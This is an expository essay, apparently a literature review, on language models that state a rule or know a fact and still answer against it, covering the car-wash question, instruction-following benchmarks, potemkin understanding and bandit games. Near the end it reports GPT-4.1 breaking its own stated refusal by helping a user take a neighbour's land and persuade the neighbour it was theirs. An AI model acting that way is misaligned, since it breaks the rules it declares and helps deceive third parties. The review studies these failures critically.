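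This benchmark can't measure selectivity because most of its versions with the requirement removed differ from the originals in several ways at once. Only 4 of 100 pairs that the team checked met the standard for CORE-100. On CORE-100, models again did worst on presence. Averaged over the ten models, p(Active) was 0.73 for presence and at least 0.92 for every other kind. Asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, models chose driving only 46% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no errors on the 16 Active presence scenarios, while GPT-5.4 was correct in 47% of its answers. The failure is common, but some models from early 2026 avoided it, at least on this small set.

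Tang (2026), in *BrainBench*, found the same weakness with different questions. One of the benchmark's 20 categories covers objects that have to travel with the user. For example, someone needs a boat repaired at a dock 100 metres along the shore and asks whether to walk or sail. Eight Claude and GPT models averaged 40.0% on that category, which tied for the hardest. The average includes zeros from two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini. The category has only five questions, and none has a version in which the object can stay behind, so a model could do well just by being cautious. It is also unclear how many times each model answered each question, because Tang reports ten runs per question but only 300 responses per model, which would be three runs of the 100 questions.

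### Prompts that seem to fix the answer

Several prompts appear to fix the problem. Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times under each of six prompts, with the car wash 100 metres away. The most effective single addition was STAR, a job interview framework, which had the model write down the situation, task, action and result in that order.

| Prompt for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Answers that recommended driving |
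|---|---|
| The question alone | 0 of 20 |
| A role as an expert adviser | 0 of 20 |
| Role and facts about the user | 6 of 20 |
| Role and STAR | 17 of 20 |
| Role, STAR and facts about the user | 19 of 20 |
| All of these and further background | 20 of 20 |

The facts about the user helped much less than STAR did, even though they included where the car was parked. Jo attributes the difference to the "task" step. In all 17 correct answers under STAR alone, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash, while in the three wrong ones it described the task in terms of the person. Once the model has written that the car must get there, it is more likely to recommend driving. This explanation is reasonable, but the sample is small, and the model may have worded the task that way because it was already heading toward the correct answer.

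In the follow-up study *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Jo switched to Claude Sonnet 4.6. The same ten-line STAR prompt now produced the right answer in 20 of 20 trials, and then in 100 of 100. Jo also placed STAR inside the prompt of more than 60 lines used by InterviewMate, an interview-coaching product. There, the model recommended driving in 0 of 20 trials with one user profile and in 6 of 20 with another.

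Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to give its conclusion before its reasoning. In a separate manual test that illustrates this, the model opened with "Short answer: Walk." It then worked through STAR, wrote that the user has to drive the car there, and ended by recommending driving. The order counts against alief, even though the text seems to show both a habit and a rule. The model gave the wrong answer before it had written the rule, and corrected itself afterwards.

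The trials don't show whether the order of the instructions was the cause, because Jo didn't test a long prompt without the answer-first instructions. The follow-up also left out the bare question, so it doesn't show how much, if at all, Sonnet 4.6 needed STAR.

Li and colleagues give a more general reason to distrust such fixes. Jo asked only the version in which driving is right, so a prompt that made the model always recommend driving would have scored just as well. Li and colleagues tested three prompts on four models, using both versions of every CORE-100 scenario. The prompts had the model think step by step, list the conditions necessary for the goal, or break the goal into steps. Only one of the twelve combinations of prompt and model reliably improved selectivity, and only by 0.04.

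GPT-5.4's results show how the usual score can mislead. Asking it to list conditions raised the share of the 500 prompts that it answered correctly every time from 65.8% to 74.8%. But on CORE-100, the same instruction left p(Active) almost unchanged and raised p(Removed) by 0.05, so selectivity fell slightly. A fourth prompt asked the model to imagine that the most salient resource or place was unavailable. This lowered DeepSeek R1's selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53, almost entirely because the model applied requirements that weren't there.

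None of this shows that STAR would fail the paired test. Li and colleagues didn't try it, and three of their four models already scored above 0.9 on the Active questions, which left little room for improvement. Jo's observation about how the model worded the task is also some evidence that STAR does more than encourage caution. Asking Sonnet 4.5 about the gift card under the same prompt would help settle this.

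### Whether the models know that the car has to be there

Tang writes that a model "knows" a car must be present to be washed, and attributes the errors to a failure to activate that knowledge. This is plausible but untested, because BrainBench scores only the answers to its brainteasers. Li and colleagues didn't ask their models about the rule separately either.

The third and fourth versions of each CORE-100 scenario also bear on alief. The third states the missing fact without giving the answer, for example by adding that "the couch is far too heavy to carry". The fourth adds an irrelevant clause of similar length, such as one about the couch's fabric cover. Stating the fact raised accuracy from 80% to 97% for Llama 4 Scout, from 87% to 98% for GPT-OSS-120B and from 90% to 99% for Qwen3-32B. The irrelevant clause made almost no difference.

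So the models that overlooked requirements most often nearly always acted on them once they were in the text. Like Ben's lapse about the closed bridge, most of these errors disappear after a reminder, which counts against alief. But these averages cover every kind of requirement, and the effect could be smaller for presence requirements alone.

Jo's first study included a rough knowledge check. After a wrong answer, Jo asked, "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?" The model then corrected itself in 19 of 20 cases when the original prompt was the bare question, and in all 20 when it included the role. This suggests the model had the relevant knowledge, but Jo acknowledges that the follow-up question practically gives the answer away.

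About six of the 58 wrong answers in that study, roughly a tenth, acknowledged that the car had to be at the car wash and still recommended walking. These come closest to the split Gendler describes. The one example Jo quotes has a simpler reading, which is that the model falsely believed the car was already there. It told the user, "You can drive your car through the wash bay when you arrive". That advice makes sense if the car is at the car wash, and someone who asks whether to walk there might seem to imply that it is.

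Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) ran a more systematic check in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* Their benchmark, SaliTrap, consists of 1,145 requests that depend on something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or filling a battery-electric car with petrol. Each request also contains prices, times or quantities that invite a calculation. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, pointed out the impossibility and declined in 54.8% of cases, and eight models did so in fewer than 30%. Models tended to do worse on requests that contained more numbers. These rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because Wu and colleagues selected requests that had already fooled strong models.

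In many answers the model mentioned the problem and did the calculation anyway. GLM-5.1, a Chinese open-weight model, did this in 44.0% of all its answers. Wu and colleagues took such answers from four models and asked each model about the impossible premise on its own. All four then rejected it more than 90% of the time. The team concludes that the models have the knowledge and that the task suppresses it.

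The check adds little for these answers, since the model had already mentioned the problem. Asking about the answers that never mentioned it would be more informative, but Wu and colleagues didn't include those. It is also unclear whether mentioning a problem and then carrying on is a habit. The user asked for a calculation, and a model trained to be helpful may give one even after noting that the plan can't work.

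Wu and colleagues also report that GLM-5.1 complied 86.2% of the time when it had recognised the problem. That percentage excludes every answer in which the model recognised the problem and declined. Including those answers lowers the figure to roughly 60%, and lowers Claude Opus 4.7's from 53.1% to under 20%.

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) has the best knowledge check among these studies. Part of its benchmark, TrapQA, consists of 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question describes a person in terms that fit both scientists, then adds one fact that rules out one of them. The model has to name the other. Two separate questions test whether the model knows how that fact applies to each scientist.

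| Model | Wrong answers | Wrong answers when both checks were right | Share of wrong answers with both checks right |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 34.5% | 55.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low reasoning | 23.9% | 19.0% | 60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning | 6.2% | 2.6% | 36.3% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 10.3% | 6.3% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low reasoning | 2.5% | 2.0% | 78.1% |

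Claude Sonnet 4.6 with low reasoning gave 699 wrong answers. In about 424 of them, it could state both relevant facts when asked directly, so ignorance can't explain those errors. But when Hu and colleagues put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, six of the eight model settings they tested made no errors, and the worst had an error rate of 3.4%. Here too, putting the facts in the text removes most of the errors, which suggests that the models fail to retrieve them at the right moment.

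It is also doubtful that the wrong answers were the familiar ones. Hu and colleagues explain the errors with a mathematical model in which a cue that was more common in training outweighs the cue that matters. The mathematical model assumes that the prompt doesn't help decide between the two, so it describes how such errors could arise but isn't evidence that they do. They tested the simplest version of the idea, that language models prefer the more famous scientist, but every model setting made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. They suggest that the errors come from narrower associations, such as one between a scientist and a particular award.

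TrapQA also contains 500 everyday questions much like the one about the car wash, with error rates from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. Only the scientist pairs come with separate knowledge questions, so these error rates don't show whether a model lacked the everyday fact or had it and didn't use it.

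## Instructions about manner and method that models fail to follow

Unlike the car wash question, some requests state the requirement that models fail to meet. The model does the task well, but not in the way it was told to. In a well-known example, users told ChatGPT to stop using em dashes, the long dashes that many readers came to treat as a sign that it had written a text, but it kept using them. OpenAI knew about this but had been unable to fix it, according to heise online's *Sam Altman: ChatGPT uses fewer em dashes*.

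On 14 November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT "finally does what it's supposed to do" when users ban em dashes in their custom instructions (standing requests that apply to every conversation). Digital Trends reproduced his post. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Achieves a New Level of Intelligence* treated the problem as solved. OpenAI claimed less on Threads. According to heise online, it said that ChatGPT had become better at avoiding the dash when custom instructions forbid it, but that its default use of the dash hadn't changed.

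Later measurements are mixed. In *The Last Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4.1 still produced 3.86 em dashes per 1,000 words under a direct ban, and DeepSeek V3 produced 1.57. GPT-5.4, a newer OpenAI model, produced none. But GPT-5.4 used few em dashes to begin with, and it also stopped using them when the prompt banned only headers, bullets and other formatting. It may therefore have complied because OpenAI weakened the habit, not because the instruction now overcomes a strong one.

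A ban on dashes is hard to keep because it applies wherever a dash could go. In a made-up example, a reply has 50 such places, and the instruction cuts the probability of a dash at each from 20% to 1%. The reply still has about a 40% chance of containing at least one dash (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). As with "fonder" and "heavy", an instruction can have a large effect that is hard to see in the output.

Instructions about manner can fail in other ways. A model may lose track of the instruction over a long text, as in Ben's lapse about the closed bridge. Something else may outweigh it, as the proverb outweighed "heavy". Or the model may restate the instruction correctly and then break it. Only this last kind of failure resembles alief. The restatement rules out forgetting, but the instruction may still just have been outweighed.

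### Habits from the training examples

The example answers that annotators write for training follow conventions such as correct spelling, tidy formatting and bullet points for lists of advice. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,012 instructions that go against such conventions, half in Chinese and half in English. One asks for ten pieces of advice on building a good physique, written without a list or separate paragraphs. The paper calls models' tendency to follow the conventions anyway "cognitive inertia".

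Only some of their eight categories concern manner. The table shows English scores, as percentages, for three that do.

| Model | Unusual formatting | Deliberate typos | Code without comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 72.7 | 83.7 | 83.7 |
| Claude Opus 4, reasoning | 47.5 | 83.7 | 80.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.8 | 45.0 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 57.9 | 56.6 | 79.7 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 21.7 | 35.7 | 85.4 |

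Annotators also expect comments in code, yet when asked to leave them out, all 22 models did so more than 60% of the time. So a convention in the training data isn't enough to produce the failure. Written reasoning helped the larger Qwen3 model a great deal with formatting and typos, but not with comments.

Some of the errors may not come from habit. One typo prompt asks for exactly one typo in the first sentence, two in the second and three in the third, and a model that miscounts will fail it. The scores also don't show whether a model that wrote a bulleted list could have said that the user didn't want one.

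*Distortion Instead of Hallucination* (2026) reports a clearer case of something the model has learned overriding an instruction. The prompts asked for academic papers from peer-reviewed journals only. Without reasoning, GPT-5.2 broke this rule in 74.8% of cases and Gemini 3 Flash in 66.0%, mostly by suggesting conference papers. In one example, the model gave correct publication details for a paper from the AAAI conference, which showed that the paper didn't qualify. But a reference usually gives the title before the venue, so the model had already chosen the paper by the time it named the conference. Reasoning improved compliance, though it also changed the mix of other errors.

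### Using the wrong kind of reasoning

A request for a particular method can conflict with the task. In *Compliance versus Sensibility*, Tan, Valentino and colleagues (2026) tested this with three kinds of reasoning: deduction (applying a general rule to reach a conclusion that is certain), induction (inferring a rule from examples) and abduction (looking for the best explanation of an observation).

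They took about 100 to 200 questions from each of four datasets, covering logic puzzles, number sequences, stories with a missing middle, and factual claims to check. Each question suits one kind of reasoning. The models received every question under three separate instructions, to use deduction, induction or abduction, so about two thirds of the instructions didn't suit the question. GPT-5.1 then classified the reasoning in each answer (Gemini 3 Flash did this for GPT-5.1's own answers). On a sample of 360 answers, its labels matched those of human annotators 89% of the time.

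On average across the models, 43.5% of answers went against the instruction and used the reasoning that suited the question, 18.6% followed an unsuitable instruction, and 5.7% did neither. In the remaining 32% or so, the instruction suited the question and the model followed it. When the instruction was unsuitable, models followed it roughly 28% of the time and used the suitable reasoning roughly 65% of the time.

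Overall compliance rates are higher than this, from 39% for Olmo 3 7B to 65.1% for Llama 3.1 8B. A model that ignored every instruction and always reasoned suitably would score about 33%, because a third of the instructions ask for the reasoning it would use anyway. Olmo scored only about six points above that. GPT-5.1 used suitable reasoning most often, in 88.1% of its answers.

On the logic puzzles, most models were clearly more accurate when they used deduction than when they obeyed an instruction not to. Training rewards correct answers, so a strong tendency to solve the problem seems to have outweighed the instruction. A sensible person might also ignore a client who insisted on a bad method, but would probably mention it.

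#### Signs of conflict inside the model

Tan and colleagues also looked for signs that the models detected the conflict. After each answer, they asked the model whether the answer was true or false and recorded the probability it gave to "true". Among correct answers, that probability averaged 0.71 when the model had followed the instruction and 0.69 when it hadn't. Among incorrect answers, the averages were 0.57 and 0.48.

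The differences are statistically significant but very small compared with the ordinary variation between answers (effect sizes of 0.09 and 0.12). Their meaning is also unclear, because most of the compliant answers came from prompts with a suitable instruction and nearly all the non-compliant answers came from prompts with an unsuitable one. An unsuitable instruction might lower the model's confidence whether or not the model obeys it.

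The probing result is stronger. Probes could identify the requested kind of reasoning from the model's internal activity almost perfectly, even when the model went on to use another kind. They were less accurate at predicting whether the model would comply. Tan and colleagues conclude that models know which reasoning the user asked for, and that failures to comply don't mainly come from failing to represent the instruction.

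That goes a little too far, because the probes only had to tell three fixed instructions apart, which they could do from the wording alone. They also read the network's activity as it processed the question, before it wrote its answer. So the instruction got into the network, but the result doesn't show that it still had an effect several paragraphs later.

To change the behaviour, the team used steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the network's activity while it writes. They calculated the pattern from pairs of answers to the same question, one compliant and one not:

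steering pattern = average of (activity for the compliant answer − activity for the non-compliant answer)

The two answers in each pair responded to the same instruction and were either both correct or both incorrect, so that the pattern would capture compliance and not accuracy. Steering raised compliance by up to 29%. When the team steered four middle layers of Olmo 3 7B, the model used deduction or induction on stories where it normally used abduction.

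This bears on the separation test because it shows that researchers can adjust compliance from inside the network. But steering seems to affect how the model answers in general, not just the balance between an instruction and a habit. When the instruction was to use abduction, stronger steering lowered accuracy, apparently because the model stopped marking its final answer in the required format. Steering in the opposite direction raised accuracy and made the model more likely to answer without reasoning.

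### Instructions lost during long reasoning

Reasoning can also make a model worse at following simple instructions. *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared models answering directly with the same models asked to think step by step first, on two benchmarks. IFEval has 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. ComplexBench has 1,150 longer instructions whose requirements depend on one another. The table shows the percentage of requirements met.

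| Model | IFEval, direct | IFEval, step by step | ComplexBench, direct | ComplexBench, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 75.2 | 59.0 | 55.8 | 54.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 79.5 | 67.5 | 66.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6 | 90.2 | 69.8 | 67.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 85.2 | 84.3 | 71.2 | 71.1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 53.0 | 56.4 | 60.4 | 58.3 |

Mixtral was the only model that improved on IFEval, and none improved on ComplexBench. The average loss on IFEval was between five and six points, but the strongest models lost less than one point. Models trained to reason did only slightly worse than their ordinary counterparts. For example, DeepSeek R1 scored 83.3% on IFEval, against 85.2% for V3.

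One explanation is that the reasoning draws the model's attention away from the requirements. Each attention head spreads a total weight of 1 over all the text so far. The team averaged the weight that fell on the words stating the requirements, then compared the two kinds of answer:

attention drop = constraint attention when answering directly − constraint attention after reasoning

The drop in attention was usually positive, but this is nearly inevitable, because if the reasoning doubles the length of the text, the average weight per token halves even if nothing else changes. More informatively, the drop was larger where reasoning had worsened compliance than where it had improved it. Length alone probably doesn't explain this difference, because the team found no meaningful link between the length of the reasoning and its effect on compliance. However, the published comparisons come from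 models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and nobody tested whether changing the attention would change compliance.

Reminders provide better evidence for forgetting. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 23 open reasoning models on MathIF, a set of 420 mathematics problems they built, each with one to three requirements such as using only lower-case letters or no commas. The best model, Qwen3-14B, met all the requirements on only 50.7% of the problems. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to current models.

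Compliance fell as the reasoning got longer. Harder problems need more reasoning, so difficulty alone could explain the drop. To test this, the team lengthened a small model's reasoning by adding the word "Wait" each time it was about to stop. The model's compliance fell steadily as they did this more often.

Then they repeated the requirements at the end of the reasoning, just before the answer. Qwen3-32B went from meeting all of them on 43.8% of problems to 59.3%, while its share of correct solutions fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. The reminder removed a little over a quarter of its failures to comply. Those failures look like forgetting, though the reminder could also have helped by emphasizing the requirements. Forgetting is a less convincing explanation for the remaining failures, which were the majority.

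These results seem to contradict *Inverse IFEval*, where reasoning mostly helped. The kind of instruction may explain some of the difference. A rule against commas is easy to overlook among other requirements, whereas the odd instruction is the main point of a prompt that asks for a text with deliberate typos. Reasoning can also stop a habit when the model detects the habit in time. In an example from Li, Yu and colleagues, a cover letter had to end with a phone number and nothing after it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet added a full stop when it answered directly. With reasoning, it first wrote that nothing could follow the number, then left the full stop out.

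### Restating an instruction and then breaking it

The same study contains what looks like the opposite case. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was told to repeat the entire request and then write a hotel advertisement without commas. It wrote in its reasoning that it should avoid commas, but its answer contained one.

But the comma is outside the advertisement, in a sentence that the model copied from the prompt: "Before saying anything or giving your answer, please repeat the exact entire request above." The user had asked for an exact copy and for no commas, and the model couldn't do both if that sentence counted as part of the request. When it answered directly, it left the sentence out and passed. Because the two instructions conflicted, the failure isn't evidence of a habit overriding a rule.

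Another example is even less like alief. The model wrote an Italian haiku without commas, as requested, but was marked as failing because its reasoning contained commas. Li, Yu and colleagues say they scored only the answer, so it is unclear how many other failures of this kind they counted. They went through more than 1,500 examples by hand but don't report how often the model stated a requirement and then broke it.

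Tan and colleagues give one example that comes closer. They told Llama 3.3 70B to use abduction to decide whether Missoula is in Montana. The model wrote that it would apply abductive reasoning to find the "most probable and simplest hypothesis", but then deduced the answer from a premise that listed Missoula among Montana's cities. However, it had only repeated the instruction's vocabulary without stating what abduction requires, and it may not have understood how abduction differs from deduction. The study doesn't count such cases either, and MathIF and *Inverse IFEval* can't identify them because they measure only whether the answer complies.

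*Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) provides the only count of cases in which models broke rules they could state. It tested models in long conversations about developing an idea under fixed constraints, then asked them to restate the constraints at the end. Their accuracy averaged 97.3%, and many of the errors came from one model whose answers hit a length limit. In 166 conversations, the model restated at least 80% of the constraints correctly but had followed them poorly.

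So the models in those 166 conversations probably hadn't forgotten the constraint, if forgetting means that it was no longer available. A constraint can be available but have no effect until someone asks about it, as happened with Ben's email. The models also restated the constraint after violating it, so the count doesn't show that any model acknowledged a constraint and then broke it. The paper leaves the cause open, but suggests that the models may have prioritized the user's latest message or producing an impressive idea.

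## Models that state a rule correctly and then break it

Three other studies asked models to state a rule or definition and also tested whether they could follow it. All three found large gaps between how well models stated the rule and how well they followed it.

A gap between stating a rule and following it can also come from inability. Many people can define a sonnet but couldn't write one, and we wouldn't call that alief. The gap resembles alief only if the wrong answer follows a familiar pattern and the model can give the right one.

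### Defining a concept and using it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques such as the haiku, nine ideas from game theory such as the zero-sum game, and 11 psychological biases such as the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They also had to classify examples, generate new ones under extra constraints, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept.

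In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to write in that scheme, it produced words that didn't rhyme, but it recognised this when the researchers showed it the result.

For concepts that a model had defined correctly, the failure rates were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. The classifying figure is twice the actual error rate, because guessing gets half of the classifications right and the team scaled the rate so that 1 stands for chance. About 27.5% of the classifications were wrong.

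The word "potemkin" comes from the fake villages of the same name, and the argument behind it concerns what a correct definition proves. Mancoridis and colleagues treat a person's grasp of a concept as a function f that sorts examples into valid and invalid ones, with f* as the correct function. A set of questions S is a "keystone" if, for every f that a person might actually have,

f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S implies f = f*

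Somebody who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will say so when defining it, and will make the same mistake in every other question about haikus. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it correctly answers the keystone questions, which would be enough to show that a person understands a concept, but still interprets the concept incorrectly.

This depends on a correct definition being a keystone for people, which the paper supports with examples but no comparison group. One of the 12 literary concepts is the Shakespearean sonnet, which needs 14 lines of iambic pentameter in a fixed rhyme scheme. The generation prompts added a theme, a required word and a further restriction, such as using no adjectives. Many people who can define a sonnet would fail to write one under those conditions.

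The models also failed more often on tasks that took more work. Averaged over the seven models, the failure rate for generating examples was about 71% in game theory, 40% for literary techniques and 16% for psychological biases. A game theory prompt might ask for a three-by-three table of payoffs with no repeated numbers and an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (those in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing). Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL got all of their game theory examples wrong. Inventing a story that shows two biases and avoids a third takes much less calculation, and Claude 3.5 made no mistakes on the bias examples. Each model gave only about ten answers per subject, but the pattern suggests that the models failed because they were unable to do the tasks.

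A second experiment is closer to a knowledge check, because it tests the model on the same item it got wrong. Each model generated a true or false example of a concept, then judged in a separate query whether the example was true. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases and Claude 3.5 in about 30%. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 had the lowest rates, at 1.5% and 2%.

Contradictions like these still need not come from habit. In one printed example from a related test, Claude made up a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, answered that they were third cousins, and then disagreed with that answer when grading it. The answer was right, so the mistake was in the grading, and it could have been an ordinary slip in working through a family tree. The rhyming example would show a habit only if the word that didn't rhyme was the one GPT-4o favoured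 without the rhyme scheme, which the team didn't measure.

### Writing out a decision rule and acting on it

In the second study, the rule and the choice appear in the same response. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemma2 models play a game with coloured buttons. Each button gives a random reward around a hidden average, and the model has 50 presses to collect as much reward as it can. Pressing the best button so far is safe, but an untried one might give more.

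A standard solution, the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, gives each button a score and presses the one with the highest:

UCB = average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the total number of presses so far and n is the number of times the model has pressed that button. The second term is a bonus for buttons it has rarely pressed. For an untried button, n is zero and the bonus counts as infinite, so the rule requires pressing every button once before repeating any.

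The largest model, Gemma2 27B, had to write out the rule, calculate the scores and then choose a button. Its reasoning counted as correct when it gave the right button the highest score, which it did in 87% of steps. After correct reasoning, it chose that button only 21% of the time. In 58% of cases it made the "greedy" choice, the highest-scoring button among those it had already tried. The paper's introduction gives this figure as 64%, but the greedy choice was the most common either way.

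In one printed response, after four presses of blue and seven of green, Gemma2 wrote that the rule is to choose the highest score. It gave the untried buttons infinite scores and said it would explore them later, but then claimed that green had the highest score and pressed green. This is closer to Gendler reaching for her absent wallet than anything in the Potemkin study, because the model broke the rule in the same response that stated it.

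But the model may have mishandled infinity. Once it has tried every button, the best tried button is also the best overall, and the researchers count that choice as correct. So every greedy error happened while at least one button was untried and had an infinite score. A model that treats "infinite" as "not yet calculated" and compares only the ordinary numbers would make exactly these errors. Replacing infinity with a large number such as 1,000 would help separate the two explanations. Also, for its reasoning to count as correct at those steps, the model only has to mark the untried buttons as infinite. In the printed response, it gave blue a score of 1.17, but its own formula gives about 1.59.

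It is also unclear whether greed is a familiar pattern. Sticking with what works is common advice, but the study doesn't trace the preference to the training text.

Schmied and colleagues found a much clearer habit in a separate test, in which they repeated one button up to 100 times in the history that the model saw. Gemma2 2B, the smallest model, chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, even when the history showed a better one. Gemma2 27B, the large model that stated the rule, did so only 14% of the time. This habit comes from repetition in the prompt, not from a famous text, and the 2B model didn't have to state a rule.

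The team then used reinforcement learning, which strengthens responses that earn a reward, to train the 2B and 9B models on the game. With up to ten repetitions in the history, the 2B model's share of copied choices fell from 70% to 35%, but the share stayed high after many repetitions. The model also tried more of the buttons. Schmied and colleagues describe this as narrowing the gap between knowing and doing, but they measured that gap in the 27B model, which they didn't train this way, and not in the models they trained.

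*PaperGuide* (2026) tested smaller models on a three-button version of the test. Qwen2.5-7B identified the best button in only 13.7% of steps and chose it in 41.6% of those. A model specially trained as a research assistant identified it in 16.5% of steps and chose it in 50.3% of those. Random guessing would identify the best button a third of the time, so these models mostly couldn't do the calculation, and their results provide little evidence about whether models act against what they know.

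*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats the gap between stating a rule and following it as a current problem. It notes that a model can avoid the problem by writing the algorithm as code for an external program to run. That would help whether the cause is habit or inability, because the model no longer carries out the steps itself.

### Familiar tasks with one condition changed

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) come closer to testing for habit in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, because each of their 11 tasks has a usual version that could interfere with the altered one. They changed one condition in each task, such as the number base in addition, and asked a simpler question to check that the model had understood the change.

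Base 9 has only the digits 0 to 8, so 25 + 36 is 62, because 5 + 6 makes one nine with two left over. The familiar answer, in base 10, is 61. For the comprehension check, the model had to give the number after a given one. In base 9 the number after 18 is 20, and a model still counting in base 10 would answer 19.

When GPT-4 answered immediately, it scored 100% on two-digit sums in base 10 and 23.4% in base 9, although it passed 90% of the checks. The table shows its scores on several tasks when it was prompted to think step by step.

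| Task and altered condition | Usual version | Altered version | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, in base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Running Python code, with lists numbered from 1 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Judging chess openings, with knights and bishops swapped | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Completing a set in the card game SET, with one rule changed | 100% | 61.0% | 96.0% |
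| Drawing objects, upside down | 86.0% | 51.0% | 99.0% |
| Logic problems, with false premises | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |

The chess result is close to the 50% expected from guessing. These results are for GPT-4 as of March 2023, so they are useful here for the experiment's design, not as a guide to current models.

For addition, inability explains much of the drop. Finding the next number is easier than adding, so a model can pass the check and still add badly. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 scored 82.3% in base 8 and 63.0% in base 16, both of which programmers use, but only 38.4% in base 11. The pull of the base-10 answer should be about as strong in base 8 as in base 9, so the large difference in scores between those two probably reflects practice. Sixteen worked examples raised the base-9 score from 38.6% to 88.4%. The examples may have taught GPT-4 the method or prompted it to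 use one it already had.

If most of the wrong answers to 25 + 36 were 61, the base-10 answer, habit would be the likelier cause, while scattered errors would suggest poor arithmetic. But the published tables give only the share of correct answers. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that the altered tasks may be inherently harder, since sums in base 9, for example, have more digits on average.

#### Upright houses and false premises

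The drawing task does show some wrong answers. GPT-4 had to write code that draws an object upside down or rotated, without using a ready-made rotation command. As a check, it also had to add a line at the top of the picture in the same response. The line should end up at the bottom if GPT-4 flips the whole picture. In two of the printed examples, GPT-4 placed the line correctly but left a house and a penguin upright.

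An upright house is a familiar output, whereas we might expect a model that simply lacked the skill to produce a mess. GPT-4 also produced messes, including poor drawings of a cake and a unicorn. The researchers report that it often failed to turn the objects, but they don't count how often. A line is also much easier to move than a house, because every part of the house has to change place.

Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4's accuracy on objects with a usual way up fell from 89.5% to 44.9% when it had to flip them, but on other objects it fell only from 72.1% to 68.6%. The second group can't serve as the control that this evidence needs, because the human raters considered orientation only for objects that have a usual one. A ball that GPT-4 hadn't flipped would still count as correct.

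The logic problems have a better control, because the altered versions take the same steps to solve. Wu and colleagues made the premises false by replacing words, for instance "dogs" with "headphones", and left the logical structure alone. GPT-4's score still fell from 80 correct answers out of 81 to 67. In the unaltered problems, the models also did better when the correct answer matched what they took to be true in the real world, which suggests that they sometimes judged the conclusion and ignored the premises.

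Inability doesn't explain those 13 extra errors well, since GPT-4 could solve nearly all the problems in their original wording. But the comprehension questions were in separate prompts, so they don't show whether GPT-4 had accepted the false premises when it made the errors.

### What a decisive test needs

Each of these studies has something that the others lack. A test that could separate habit from inability would combine four features:

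1. The same model states the rule and gives the answer in one exchange, so that forgetting is a less likely explanation.
2. The model states the rule, and applies it to an easy case, before it answers. Models can recall a rule after breaking it without having used it.
3. Every familiar item has an unfamiliar control of equal difficulty, which requires the same steps but has no well-known answer to compete with the right one.
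4. Researchers count the familiar wrong answers separately from all other errors.

Ciphers would suit such a test because decoding takes the same steps whatever the message contains. The model could state the shift, decode a word letter by letter, and then write the whole word. In half the items, the correct word would be an unlikely one that resembles a likely one, such as "owl" in a sentence where "own" is more likely. The error to look for is the kind Llama 3 made when it wrote "infield" for "infidel". The other half would be controls, in which the context favours neither word, to measure how often the model joins letters incorrectly when no likelier word is available.

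Suppose a model states the rule and decodes every letter correctly in 200 pairs of items. The invented results below show what each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | Errors on familiar items | Errors that are the likelier word | Errors on control items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | 60 | 55 | 8 |
| Inability | 60 | 12 | 57 |

Both models score 70% on the familiar items, so that score alone can't distinguish them. The comparison resembles the selectivity measure from the car wash question, except that it removes the familiar answer instead of the fact that makes one option correct. A result like the first row would show that the model can apply the rule, but it wouldn't exclude a strong prior that outweighs the rule.

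### Tests from 2026

Two recent studies include part of this design, a conflict between a stated rule and a familiar pattern. *Absurd World* (2026) uses small, fully specified tasks whose rules contradict what a model has learned to expect, and *When Models Ignore Definitions* (2026) gives new meanings to logic operators such as AND and OR.

*Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) first asks the model for its rule. GPT-4.1 said it would refuse all requests for burglary instructions. It then gave advice to a user who wanted to "snag a piece of my neighbor's yard" and convince the neighbour that the plot was really the user's. Broken absolute refusals made up 82% of all the violations found. This example is weak, though, because the test classed the request as burglary, but claiming part of a neighbour's garden isn't burglary, and GPT-4.1 may not have applied its rule to it. There is also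 no obvious familiar answer that replaced the refusal.

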